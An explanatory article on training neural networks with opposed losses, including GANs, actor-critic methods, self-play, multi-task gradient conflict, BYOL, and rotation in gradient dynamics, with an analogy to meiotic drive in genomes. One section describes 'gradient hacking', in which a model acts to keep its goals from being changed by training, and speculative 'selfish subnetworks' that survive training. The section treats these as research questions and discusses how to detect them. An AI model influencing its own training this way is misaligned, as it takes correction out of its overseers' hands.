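# Neural networks trained together with opposed objectives, and what they show about conflict inside a learning system

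## Networks trained together, and the comparison with conflict inside a genome

Most neural networks learn from a single measure of success. Some machine-learning systems instead train two or more networks, or one network in two roles, at the same time on different measures, and in some of these systems, when one part does better, another tends to do worse. In the best-known example, the generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces fake images and a second learns to pick them out. Engineers build in such conflicts on purpose because competition can improve both parts, but the conflicts also produce characteristic failures. Those failures bear on the more speculative question of whether an ordinary network, with only one measure of success, could come to contain a part that survives training at the expense of the rest. Biologists have known for about a century that something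 similar happens in genomes, where a gene can spread through a population while harming the organisms that carry it.

### Weights, losses and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, puts them through a long series of simple operations that depend on the weights, and outputs other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them automatically.

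Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good. For the dog classifier a common choice is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A correct label given probability 0.9 costs about 0.1, and one given probability 0.1 costs about 2.3. Gradient descent is the standard way of bringing the loss down. At each step a computer works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves all the weights a short distance downhill:

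new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

and repeats the procedure a very large number of times. With one loss, gradient descent settles under a broad range of conditions at a local minimum, a point from which no small change helps. That guarantee fails for systems with several interacting losses, as Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, point out. In their formal definition each component has its own weights and its own loss, but each loss depends on everybody's weights. While one component moves downhill, the others are moving too, and they change the shape of the hill. For Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, this is what separates a game from an optimization problem: each player's cost depends partly on weights that the player cannot control.

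### Generators, critics and self-play

In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed the pairing of a generator with a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator receives an image x, sometimes real and sometimes generated, and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that the image is real. One quantity scores both networks:

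V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

Training moves the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it. Suppose the discriminator assigns a fake image a 0.1 probability of being real. The image then contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1, to V. If the generator improves until the same discriminator assigns its image a probability of 0.9, the contribution drops to about −2.3, and the discriminator loses as much as the generator gains. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. They proved that if both networks had unlimited capacity and the discriminator reached its optimum at every step, the generator would end up reproducing the distribution of the real data. The discriminator could then do no better than assign every input a probability of 1/2.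 They acknowledged that the proof does not cover the limited networks used in practice.

They also recommended training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead of minimizing log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. In that region log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat, so the generator has little gradient to learn from. With the change, the generator still gains from the discriminator's mistakes, but the two networks' scores no longer cancel exactly.

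Actor-critic systems come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward. The actor is the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The critic is a second learned function that predicts how much reward will follow an action. The critic is trained to minimize its prediction error. In many versions, the actor is trained to maximize the critic's prediction.

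Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, compare this arrangement with the GAN. In both, one network produces an action or an image and a second evaluates it. Only the second has direct access to the rewards or the real images, so the first has to learn through the second. However, a discriminator scores better when the generator's fakes are poor, whereas a critic is scored only on how accurately it predicts and does not benefit from a bad actor. Pfau and Vinyals therefore describe the usual actor and critic losses as complementary.

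They also show how an actor and a critic can become adversaries even when nothing in the critic's loss sets it against the actor. In their example, an actor paints an image, and the environment randomly shows either that image or a real one, giving a reward of 1 if it shows the real one. The actor's image cannot affect this choice. The critic nevertheless learns which visual features go with reward, and the actor shifts its images towards those features. The true reward does not rise, so the critic soon learns to predict less reward for them. With a few adjustments, such as hiding the real image from the actor, this setup is a GAN. The loss functions alone therefore do not show whether two components are opposed, and a proper test must consider how a change in one affects the other.

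In self-play, an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit the method with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. The conflict comes from the rules of the game, and a single set of weights may play both sides. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, for instance, have one language model play both sides of two-player text games and give each side +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The two sides' results always average zero, however well the model plays, so they cannot train it on that average. Instead, they treat each side in turn as the learner, hold the opponent's moves fixed as part of the environment, and add the two resulting gradients. The model had already learned from a larger model's games, and self-play raised its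 mean score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 62.5 to 64.9 per cent.

### Zero-sum games and Nash equilibrium

The children's game Matching Pennies is enough to introduce game theory's exact terms for these situations. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

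| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **First player: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The game is zero-sum because the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

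No cell of the table is an equilibrium. If both players show heads, the second does better by switching to tails. The first then does better by switching to tails too, the second goes back to heads, and so on. At equilibrium, each player chooses at random with equal odds. Every strategy earns zero on average against such an opponent, so neither player can gain by deviating. The solution of the idealized GAN is also an equilibrium, in which the generator matches the data and the discriminator outputs 1/2. Gradient descent may not find an equilibrium even when one exists.

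An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the players, either. Zhang and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. If both prisoners lie to the police, each serves 2 years, and if both confess, each serves 7. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does (1 year instead of 2, or 7 instead of 8), so both confess and serve a total of 14 years instead of the 4 they would have served if both had lied. The game is not zero-sum, since the total number of years depends on the prisoners' choices. It shows that a system can end up worse off when each part does what is best by its own measure.

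### Genes that cheat

A similar conflict occurs inside genomes. Most animals and plants carry two copies of most of their genes, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy a 50 per cent chance of reaching any given offspring. The geneticist James Crow, quoted in *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)* (Zanders and Malik, 2015), likened meiosis to a well-designed experiment that tests genes fairly in many combinations but is in constant danger from cheaters. A gene that cheats by reaching more than half of the offspring is called a meiotic driver.

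One of the best-studied drivers is the t-haplotype in house mice, a block of genes on chromosome 17 that are inherited together. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a male with one copy passes it to 90–100 per cent of his offspring. Genes in the block disturb the signals that control how sperm swim. Sperm that carry the block also carry a variant protein that partly restores their swimming, and the protein does not spread to sperm without the block. But a mouse with two copies dies or is sterile, depending on the variant of the block. This harm offsets the advantage in transmission, so the share of mice that carry the block ranges from zero to about 30 per cent across populations. Maize also has a driver, an abnormal version of chromosome 10, which reaches roughly 70 to 83 per cent of a female carrier's offspring.

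A driver can spread even if it harms the organism. Suppose a carrier would normally have 100 offspring, 50 of which would inherit a given gene. If the gene is instead passed to 95 per cent of offspring but reduces their number by a fifth, the carrier has 80 offspring and 76 of them inherit the gene. The harm can be quite general. Bradshaw, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of meiotic drive*, found that stalk-eyed flies with a driving X chromosome are less able to make ATP, the molecule that powers cells, and eat more to compensate.

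Harm like this favours genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress the driver, and the review *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* describes the arms races that can follow. A suppressed driver may have no visible effect. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, one driver on the X chromosome disables sperm that carry a Y, so that more than 80 per cent of a male's offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this happen, because a gene on another chromosome usually silences the driver. Presgraves and colleagues explain that researchers often discovered such hidden drivers only when they crossed different populations or species, which put the driver into a genome without the matching suppressor.

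Drive is only one form of intragenomic conflict. The evolutionary biologists Andy Gardner and Francisco Úbeda give a general definition: genes in the same organism conflict when their inclusive-fitness interests disagree. A gene's inclusive fitness counts the reproduction of its carrier and of the carrier's relatives, and weights each individual by relatedness, which is roughly the chance that the individual has a copy of the gene. The effect of some change in the organism is then

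ΔH = sum, over everyone affected, of (change in reproductive success × relatedness)

and two genes conflict over the change if ΔH is positive for one and negative for the other. Take a father who can help a daughter at some cost to himself. Let the benefit to her be 1 and the cost to him 0.75. An ordinary gene has a one-half chance of being in the daughter, so its ΔH is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. A gene on his X chromosome is certain to be in her, since a father passes his X to every daughter, and its ΔH is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. At a cost below 0.5 both genes would gain from the help, and the conflict would disappear. "Interest" is shorthand here. A gene wants nothing, but genes that leave more copies become common, and those that remain look as if they had been pursuing that end.

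Two parts of a system can have opposite effects without being in conflict under this definition. If the animals in a population are too small on average, a mutation that makes them larger may spread even if it makes them slightly too large, and a second mutation that makes them smaller may then spread. The mutations change body size in opposite directions, but both help the same organism reproduce. Similarly, a network can easily have one weight that raises an output and another that lowers it, both of which help reduce the same loss.

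### The idea of a selfish subnetwork

Natural selection and gradient descent are both optimization processes. In *Genes did misalignment first*, Elmore (2025), who trained as an evolutionary biologist, asks whether part of a network could get around gradient descent as a meiotic driver gets around meiosis. AI safety researchers use the term "gradient hacking" for the possibility that a model, or part of one, influences its own training updates. In the version they discuss most, the model has goals, predicts that training might change them, and adjusts its behaviour to prevent this. Elmore's closest analogy for this version is cancer. Elmore compares meiotic drive to a simpler possibility, in which some circuits happen to resist rewriting and so survive training. Elmore expects this mainly where updates do not reach a part of the network, or where disturbing that part would raise the loss.

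Elmore labels these ideas as speculation and says the analogy has a large gap, because gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes during meiosis. Recombination changes which genes are inherited together, so a gene that benefits from particular partners in one generation may be separated from them in the next. As a rule, a gene therefore does best by helping to build a healthy organism. The t-haplotype is an exception because five inverted stretches of chromosome suppress the exchange and keep its genes together.

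A selfish subnetwork would be a part of a trained network that persists or spreads through training at the expense of the whole network's objective. Whether any exist is an open question, and it is hard to say what one would look like. Geneticists could recognize the t-haplotype because fair inheritance would pass it to half the offspring, and they found it in nine-tenths or more. Nobody knows what a fair share would be for a group of weights. An ordinary network has one loss for all its weights, and researchers have no explicit second objective to compare with it.

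In a GAN or a self-play system, engineers specify the opposed objectives as loss functions or game rules. Researchers therefore know that a conflict exists and can measure how it affects the path of the weights, the outputs, and each part's performance when the other stops learning. They can then take the same measurements on a network with a single loss to look for conflict that nobody designed. A measurement that fails to detect the conflict between a generator and a discriminator is unlikely to detect a weaker, undesigned one.

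## What makes two training objectives opposed

A generator and a discriminator are in conflict by design, but many systems with two losses are harder to classify. Take two components, A and B, with weights a and b. Their losses, LA and LB, may each depend on both sets of weights. In one step of gradient descent, A changes its own weights by −η times the slopes of LA, where η is the step size. This also changes B's loss, by roughly

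change in LB ≈ −η × (slopes of LA with respect to a) · (slopes of LB with respect to a)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is negative, LB rises, so the step that helped A has hurt B. The objectives are opposed wherever this happens. A's learning can harm B without B's learning harming A, and the objectives can be opposed at one stage of training and not at another.

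### Four ways in which two losses can be related

In a zero-sum game, LA = −LB, so every step that lowers LA raises LB by the same amount. If LB were −3LA + 7, subtracting 7 and dividing by 3 would make the game zero-sum without changing what either component should do. Game theorists call a two-player game strictly competitive if the players rank every pair of outcomes in opposite order. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves that rescaling one player's payoffs turns such a game into a zero-sum one, provided that the payoffs are linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed. Average payoffs meet this condition when players choose their moves at random.

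The GAN with the altered generator loss, −log D(G(z)), falls just short of being strictly competitive. On a single fake image, a higher D always helps the generator and hurts the discriminator, but across two images, the same change can help both networks. If the discriminator gives one fake a probability of 0.1 and another 0.8, the generator's average loss is 1.26 and the discriminator's average loss on the fakes is 0.86. If both probabilities were 0.5, both losses would fall to 0.69, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

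Losses like these are partly opposed. Any two losses split into a common part S and a disputed part R:

LA = S + R and LB = S − R, where S = (LA + LB)/2 and R = (LA − LB)/2

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) analyses two-player games using this split, with a correction for payoffs that a player's own choices cannot change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, S is the average sentence: 2 years if both prisoners lie, 4.5 if one confesses and 7 if both do. Each confession therefore adds 2.5 years to the common part, but it also moves the disputed part, R, 3.5 years in the confessor's favour, so the confessor serves one year less. A game is zero-sum up to a shift if S is constant, and there is no conflict between the players if R is constant.

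In a nested system, B learns to make accurate predictions and A uses them:

LB = average error of B's predictions
LA = −(average of what B predicts for A)

LB does not reward A's failure, but A and B are still opposed when B corrects an overestimate. Suppose B predicts a reward of 10 for an action that earns 4. Lowering the prediction to 9 cuts B's squared error from 36 to 25 but raises A's loss from −10 to −9. When B corrects an underestimate, both losses fall. If B had predicted 2, raising the prediction to 3 would have cut its squared error from 4 to 1 and lowered A's loss from −2 to −3.

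In the shared case, every weight descends the same loss, which may be a sum of several terms:

LA = LB = L1 + L2 + …

A small enough step by either component cannot raise the other's loss, because the two have the same loss.

These formulas are for pairs. With three or more components, a zero sum is little evidence of conflict, because one can always add a player whose loss is minus the total of the others, as Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*. They also show that opposition does not determine how the weights move. In one of their examples, one player controls the weight x and has the loss x² + y², while its opponent controls y and has the loss −(x² + y²). The game is zero-sum, yet neither weight affects the other's update, and together the updates are ordinary gradient descent on x² − y². By contrast, the losses x(y −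 1) and −(x − 1)y do not sum to zero, but gradient descent on them circles the point (1, 1). The Jacobian, a table of how each weight's update changes with every other weight, distinguishes the two situations.

### Several tasks in one sum

Researchers often train one network on several tasks at once by adding up the task losses, and they often speak of "conflict" between the tasks. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two task gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which means that they point more than 90 degrees apart. Take a network with only two weights, and let the gradients of the two task losses be

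g1 = (4, 0) and g2 = (−1, 1)

Suppose two tasks share two parameters, and the gradients of their losses are (4, 0) and (−1, 1). The cosine between these gradients is about −0.71. Gradient descent on the summed loss uses the summed gradient, (3, 1). A small step with learning rate η lowers the first task's loss by about 12η and raises the second's by about 2η, so the total falls by about 10η.

Task 2 got worse, but both weights were updated to lower the total loss, and neither was trained on task 1 alone. The harm to task 2 is a tradeoff within a single objective, much as two mutations can push body size in opposite directions while both help the same animal to reproduce. A looser definition of conflict would also be useless, because it would apply to almost all training. Almost every loss is a sum over training examples, and the gradients of different examples disagree all the time. *Prompt-agnostic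 Language Models* (2026) found disagreement even between different wordings of the same task. The gradients pointed in broadly similar directions overall but had opposite signs on many individual weights.

The sum of two objectives' gradients is not always the gradient of a shared loss. In self-play with one set of weights, it differs from the gradient of the summed losses because each side's gradient is computed with the other side's moves held fixed.

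Yu and colleagues themselves write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They suspect harm when two other conditions hold as well: one gradient is much larger than the other, and the curvature is high, so that the slopes change quickly along the step. The larger gradient then dominates, the favoured task gains less than its slope predicted, and the other task loses more. Their remedy, gradient surgery, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

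new g1 = g1 − (g1 · g2 / |g2|²) × g2

and likewise for g2. In the example, the new gradients are (2, 2) and (0, 1), which add up to (2, 3). A step now lowers the first loss by 8η and the second by η. Both tasks improve, but the total falls by 9η instead of 10η. The method therefore gives something up when steps are small, and can gain when high curvature makes the ordinary step overshoot.

Yu and colleagues reported gains of more than 30 percentage points on a set of reinforcement-learning tasks. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites two large later studies, both from 2022, in which ordinary training matched such specialized methods once the researchers had tuned the weight of each task in the sum.

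Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, tested whether conflict between gradients matters. They trained a small transformer both to answer questions about 5 × 5 coloured grids and to produce such grids from descriptions. Across 63 runs, the amount of conflict a quarter of the way through training barely predicted the final average of the two accuracies (rank correlation −0.20, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.46 to 0.08). Their version of gradient surgery ended with conflict in 64 per cent of the groups of weights, compared with 42 per cent for ordinary training, yet the scores were almost the same (0.820 and 0.814). In a further experiment, they suppressed the conflict by increasing amounts, and the final score stayed about the same. The models were small enough to train on a laptop, so larger ones may behave differently,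 but these results suggest that the angle between gradients should not be treated as a sign of harm.

Whether the tasks' losses are added together at all can matter far more. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, fine-tuned a language model on example answers in mathematics, science, logic and coding. Its accuracy on logic problems rose from 31 to 34 per cent when they mixed the four tasks, but fell to 9 per cent when they trained on one task after another. Sequential training minimises only the current task's loss, which contains no penalty for damage to the others. With reinforcement learning, however, the updates for different tasks were almost at right angles to one another, and training in sequence raised logic accuracy to 43 per cent.

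### Two networks with no joint loss

Multi-task training has disagreement but a single loss. Self-distillation, in which a network learns from a copy of itself, has the reverse combination. The best-known version is BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* as a way to learn useful descriptions of images without labels. Two networks receive differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph. The online network, with weights θ, tries to predict the output of the target network, with weights ξ, and gradient descent on θ reduces the prediction error. The target network does not descend any loss. Its weights simply drift towards those of the online network:

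new ξ = τξ + (1 − τ)θ

where τ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training.

BYOL grew out of an experiment with random networks. A simple classifier labelled 1.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly using features from a randomly initialized network, and 18.8 per cent using features from a second network trained only to predict the outputs of a fixed random network. BYOL in effect repeats this improvement continuously, and reached 74.3 per cent. BYOL's two networks could in principle eliminate the prediction error by giving the same output for every image, a failure called collapse, but Grill and colleagues did not observe this.

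They suspected that no loss exists for which BYOL's training is gradient descent on θ and ξ together, and compared this with the GAN. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved the conjecture in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, both for BYOL and for a simpler variant in which the target is the online network's own current output, treated as a constant. A version of that variant with two weights shows the reasoning. Let the network turn the input 1 into a, and let a predictor multiply this by b. The loss is ½(ba − a)², but training ignores the fact that the second a, the target, can change. The slopes it uses are

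for a: b(ba − a) = ab² − ab
for b: a(ba − a) = a²b − a²

If these were the slopes of a single function, the first would change with b at the same rate as the second changes with a. The rates are 2ab − a and 2ab − 2a, so no such function exists.

The online and target networks are still not opposed, because the target network has no loss for the online network to raise, and it adopts whatever the online network learns. The nested case is the closest of the four, since one network learns to predict accurately and the other uses the result.

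Ponce and colleagues also studied a simplified setting where each network only multiplies its input by a matrix. There, ordinary descent on the prediction error always leads to collapse, whereas weights that start near one of BYOL's solutions generally settle there. But when they trained full-sized networks on video for 300,000 steps, the weights never settled, although accuracy rose at first. Neither weights that never settle nor the lack of a joint loss is enough to diagnose a conflict. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) says that researchers are still actively studying why such methods avoid collapse.

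Coupled training of this kind is still used. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) presents a large general-purpose vision model from Meta. *Growing to See* (2026) uses the DINOv3 recipe, in which a moving average of the learning network supplies the targets. *Human-JEPA* (2026) trains a model of human movement with a similar moving-average teacher.

Other researchers have replaced the arrangement with a single loss. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) adds to the prediction error a penalty that pushes the network's outputs towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction. The prediction error alone would favour a constant output, but a constant output has no spread, so the penalty rules out collapse. The two terms favour different outputs, but training adjusts every weight to reduce their sum, so this is a trade-off in the shared case. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loss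 to video with one network and no separate target. It matches or beats V-JEPA 2, a leading model with a moving-average target, using 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. Two systems can therefore do the same job but belong to different cases, depending on how engineers train them.

### How far the GAN resembles an actor and a critic

Pfau and Vinyals's comparison of GANs with actor-critic systems is a useful check on the boundary between opposed and nested losses. Pfau and Vinyals write both systems as one problem inside another. A judge (the discriminator or critic) minimizes a loss F, on the assumption that a maker (the generator or actor) has already found its best reply to that judge by minimizing a loss f:

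| | Judge's loss F | Maker's loss f |
|---|---|---|
| **GAN** | −average log D(real) − average log(1 − D(fake)) | −average log D(fake) |
| **Actor-critic** | average gap between predicted and actual reward | −average predicted reward |

The right-hand column is nearly the same for both systems because in each one the maker tries to get a high score from the judge. Pfau and Vinyals turn an actor-critic system into a GAN by starting from the painting game described in the previous section and making four changes. They hide the real image from the actor, replace the critic's usual squared error with the discriminator's logarithmic loss, rescale the gradient that the critic passes back, and skip the actor's update whenever the environment shows a real image.

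A critic differs from a discriminator in its objective, F, because a critic is scored only on accuracy. This difference disappears in the painting game, where the actor's images always earn a reward of 0. Any positive prediction for those images is therefore too high, and every correction lowers it, which works against the actor.

In most environments, some actions earn more than others. When the actor finds a better action, the critic should raise its prediction, and both losses can fall together. Opposition can still arise if the critic has overestimated an action and the actor moves towards it, but an accurate critic removes this opposition. An accurate discriminator increases the opposition because it is the hardest for the generator to fool.

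The comparison also leaves out some actor-critic systems. In many of them, the actor learns from the actual rewards, and the critic only supplies a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward that makes the updates less noisy. Pfau and Vinyals note that even a bad baseline leaves these updates correct on average. Such an actor cannot gain from the critic's overestimates, because its objective does not include the critic's score.

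The main systems with more than one component or loss term fall into the four cases as follows, based on their losses, with an ordinary network for comparison.

| System | What training lowers | Case |
|---|---|---|
| GAN, original losses | Discriminator: −V. Generator: V | Zero-sum |
| GAN, altered generator loss | Discriminator: −V. Generator: −log D(fake) | Partly opposed |
| Self-play in two-player games such as chess and Go | Each side: minus its own result | Zero-sum |
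| One language model in two competing roles | Each role: minus its own score | Zero-sum if the scores cancel, otherwise partly opposed |
| Curiosity: a policy rewarded for a predictor's mistakes | Predictor: its error. Policy: minus that error, often with an ordinary reward added | Partly opposed; zero-sum if curiosity is the only reward |
| Gradient reversal, which trains some layers to raise part of the loss | Classifier: error in detecting an unwanted feature. Shared layers: error on the main task, minus the classifier's error | Partly opposed |
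| Actor with a critic that scores its actions | Critic: prediction error. Actor: minus the predicted reward | Nested |
| Policy trained in a learned world model | Model: error in predicting the environment. Policy: minus the reward inside the model | Nested |
| BYOL and other methods with a moving-average target | Online network: prediction error. Target network: nothing | Nested, with no opposition |
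| LeJEPA and LeVJEPA | All weights: prediction error plus a penalty | Shared |
| Multi-task training | All weights: the sum of the task losses | Shared |
| Ordinary network | All weights: one loss | Shared |

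## Why training on two opposed losses can rotate instead of converging

The update field gives the direction and speed in which training would move each of a system's weights, at every possible setting of those weights. Training comes to rest only at a critical point, where the field is zero. With a single loss, weights that start close to a critical point move towards it or away from it. With two opposed losses, they can also circle it without getting any closer.

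### One loss produces no rotation near a minimum

With one loss L, each weight's update is minus the slope of L with respect to that weight. The Jacobian has a row for each weight's update and a column for each weight. Its entries are the second derivatives of L with the sign reversed, so it is minus the matrix called the Hessian of L. The Jacobian is symmetric because, as in the test applied to BYOL, changing one weight affects the slope for a second weight at the same rate as changing the second affects the slope for the first.

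The loss L = x² + xy + y² has its minimum at (0, 0). Its update field is (−2x − y, −x − 2y), and the Jacobian of that field has the rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). At (1, 1) the update is (−3, −3), and at (1, −1) it is (−1, 1). Both updates point directly at the minimum, and each is a multiple of the displacement from it. These two displacements are therefore eigenvectors of the Jacobian, and the multipliers, −3 and −1, are their eigenvalues. If training took infinitely small steps, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ would change as e^(λt) over time t, so the weights would return to the minimum along any eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue.

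If the Jacobian has a pair of complex eigenvalues, a + bi and a − bi, the weights rotate around the critical point at b radians per unit of time, while their distance from it changes roughly as e^(at). They spiral inwards if a is negative and outwards if a is positive. A critical point is stable, meaning that nearby weights return to it, if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

With two weights, one formula shows when rotation occurs. Any Jacobian of this size has rows of the form (p, q + s) and (q − s, r), and its eigenvalues are

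(p + r)/2 ± √( ((p − r)/2)² + q² − s² )

A single loss makes the Jacobian symmetric, so s = 0. The number under the root then cannot be negative, and both eigenvalues are real. Symmetric tables of any size also have only real eigenvalues, which rules out rotation near a minimum of one loss. (Momentum or overly large steps can still make the weights overshoot and swing back.)

With two losses, the updates of x and y come from different functions, so the two cross-effects need not match, and s can take any value. Letcher and colleagues split the Jacobian of every game into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, where each entry of the antisymmetric part is minus its mirror image. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, training amounts to descent on one function, even if the players have different losses. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, training conserves a quantity, much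 as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy, and the weights can never settle. Most games have both parts. In a zero-sum game with two weights, q is always zero because the players' losses have opposite second derivatives. By the formula, rotation begins only when s² exceeds the sum of the other two terms, so an antisymmetric part is necessary for rotation but does not guarantee it.

### A two-weight game that spirals outwards

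Let one player control x and try to lower f = xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The update field is (−y, x), which at every point is at right angles to the line from the origin. The Jacobian has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are i and −i. Infinitely small steps would carry the weights round a circle. A real step is a short straight line along the tangent, so it ends slightly outside the circle. With a step size of 0.1,

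new x = x − 0.1y and new y = y + 0.1x

(new x)² + (new y)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²)

The squared distance from the solution grows by 1 per cent at every step. After 100 steps, the weights have circled the solution about one and a half times and are 1.64 times as far from it as at the start. With a smaller step size, the weights move away more slowly. At 0.01, they need 1,000 steps to cover the same angle, and the distance still grows by 5 per cent over those steps.

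Updating the players in turn does not bring them to the solution either. If y is updated second, using the new value of x, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant, so the weights move around a slightly flattened circle forever.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in a GAN with only two weights, which they call the Dirac-GAN. All its real data are the number 0, and its generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator multiplies its input by a weight ψ, and a higher result means that it rates the input as more likely to be fake. The generator lowers, and the discriminator raises, the quantity

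−log(1 + e^(−ψθ)) − log 2

Near the solution, where θ and ψ are both 0, the Dirac-GAN's objective is approximately ½ψθ plus a constant. Its training dynamics there are therefore approximately those of the game f = xy at half speed, with eigenvalues of ±½i.

Suppose the generator's output θ starts at 1 and the discriminator's weight ψ starts at 0. The discriminator raises ψ, which pushes θ down towards the real data at 0. When θ gets there, ψ is at its highest, so θ keeps falling. The discriminator then lowers ψ until it is negative, which pushes θ back up past 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved that θ² + ψ² stays constant under infinitely small steps, and that simultaneous steps of any size always move the weights outwards. In their simulations, alternating updates produced stable cycles, and training the two networks at different speeds did not help. With the altered generator loss that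 Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, infinitely small steps do converge, but extremely slowly.

The weights keep circling because nothing rewards the discriminator for becoming flat once the fakes match the real data. Mescheder and colleagues argue that image GANs have the same problem. Real photographs make up a thin slice of all possible arrangements of pixels, and a discriminator's scores can slope steeply in directions that lead out of this slice without its classifications getting worse. They also cite a 2017 proof by Nagarajan and Kolter that, under some further assumptions, GAN training converges from starting points near the equilibrium if the data spread out in every direction.

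### Relative learning speeds can decide whether a solution is stable

In a second two-weight game, the result depends on how fast the players learn. Let

f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2

where x descends at rate 1 and y ascends at rate t. The updates are x − 2y for x and t(2x − y) for y, so the Jacobian has the rows (1, −2) and (2t, −t). A two-weight Jacobian has two eigenvalues with negative real parts exactly when its determinant is positive and its diagonal entries have a negative sum. The determinant is 3t, which is always positive. The sum is 1 − t, so the origin is stable only if t is greater than 1.

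| Rate of y, t | Eigenvalues | Path near the origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 ± 1.20i | Spirals outwards |
| 1 | ±1.73i | Circles |
| 2 | −0.5 ± 2.40i | Spirals inwards |
| 14 | −6 and −7 | Approaches without rotating |

If y stays fixed at 0, f is −x²/2, so x = 0 is the maximum of x's loss. Moving x in either direction lowers that loss, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. But when x moves, y's best response becomes y = 2x, which makes f equal to 3x²/2. This is lowest at x = 0, so if y adapts fast enough, moving x away from the origin raises x's loss.

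Game theorists call such a point a strict local minmax point. There, y is at a strict local best response, and x cannot gain from a small move once y has readjusted. Earlier researchers had mainly studied equal learning rates and the limit in which one player learns infinitely faster. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, proved that, leaving aside degenerate cases, a critical point of a zero-sum game is stable at every ratio of learning rates above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minmax point. Other critical points become unstable once the ratio is high enough. A strict local Nash equilibrium is stable at every ratio. In one of their examples, a game with four weights, the threshold is 2. They also trained GANs on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and found that the ratio had a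 large effect on performance.

For a single loss, relative speeds cannot have this effect as long as steps are infinitely small. Let weight i have its own positive rate rᵢ, and let gᵢ be the slope of L with respect to it. The weight then moves at the speed −rᵢgᵢ, so the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −(r₁g₁² + r₂g₂² + …)

This is negative everywhere except at critical points, whatever the rates are. A critical point is non-degenerate if the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue there. If such a point is a minimum, it lies at the bottom of a bowl. Weights that start low enough in the bowl cannot climb out, and the loss keeps falling until they reach the bottom, so the point is stable. If the point is not a minimum, some settings arbitrarily close to it have a lower loss. From there the loss can only fall further, so the weights can never come back, and the point is unstable. This holds for every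 choice of rates, so changing them never changes which of these points are stable.

Different learning rates do not introduce rotation either. If R is the diagonal matrix of learning rates and H is the Hessian, the Jacobian becomes −RH. This matrix is usually not symmetric, but its eigenvalues are real because they are the same as those of the symmetric matrix −√R H √R.

If a stable solution becomes unstable when one group of weights learns faster than another, and the steps are small, this is evidence that the weights are not descending a single loss. The inference fails with larger steps, because a high enough learning rate makes any weight overshoot. The proof also doesn't cover critical points with flat directions, which are common in neural networks because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Stability at every ratio of learning rates doesn't show that there is only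 one loss, since strict Nash equilibria are also stable at every ratio.

### No method converges in every game

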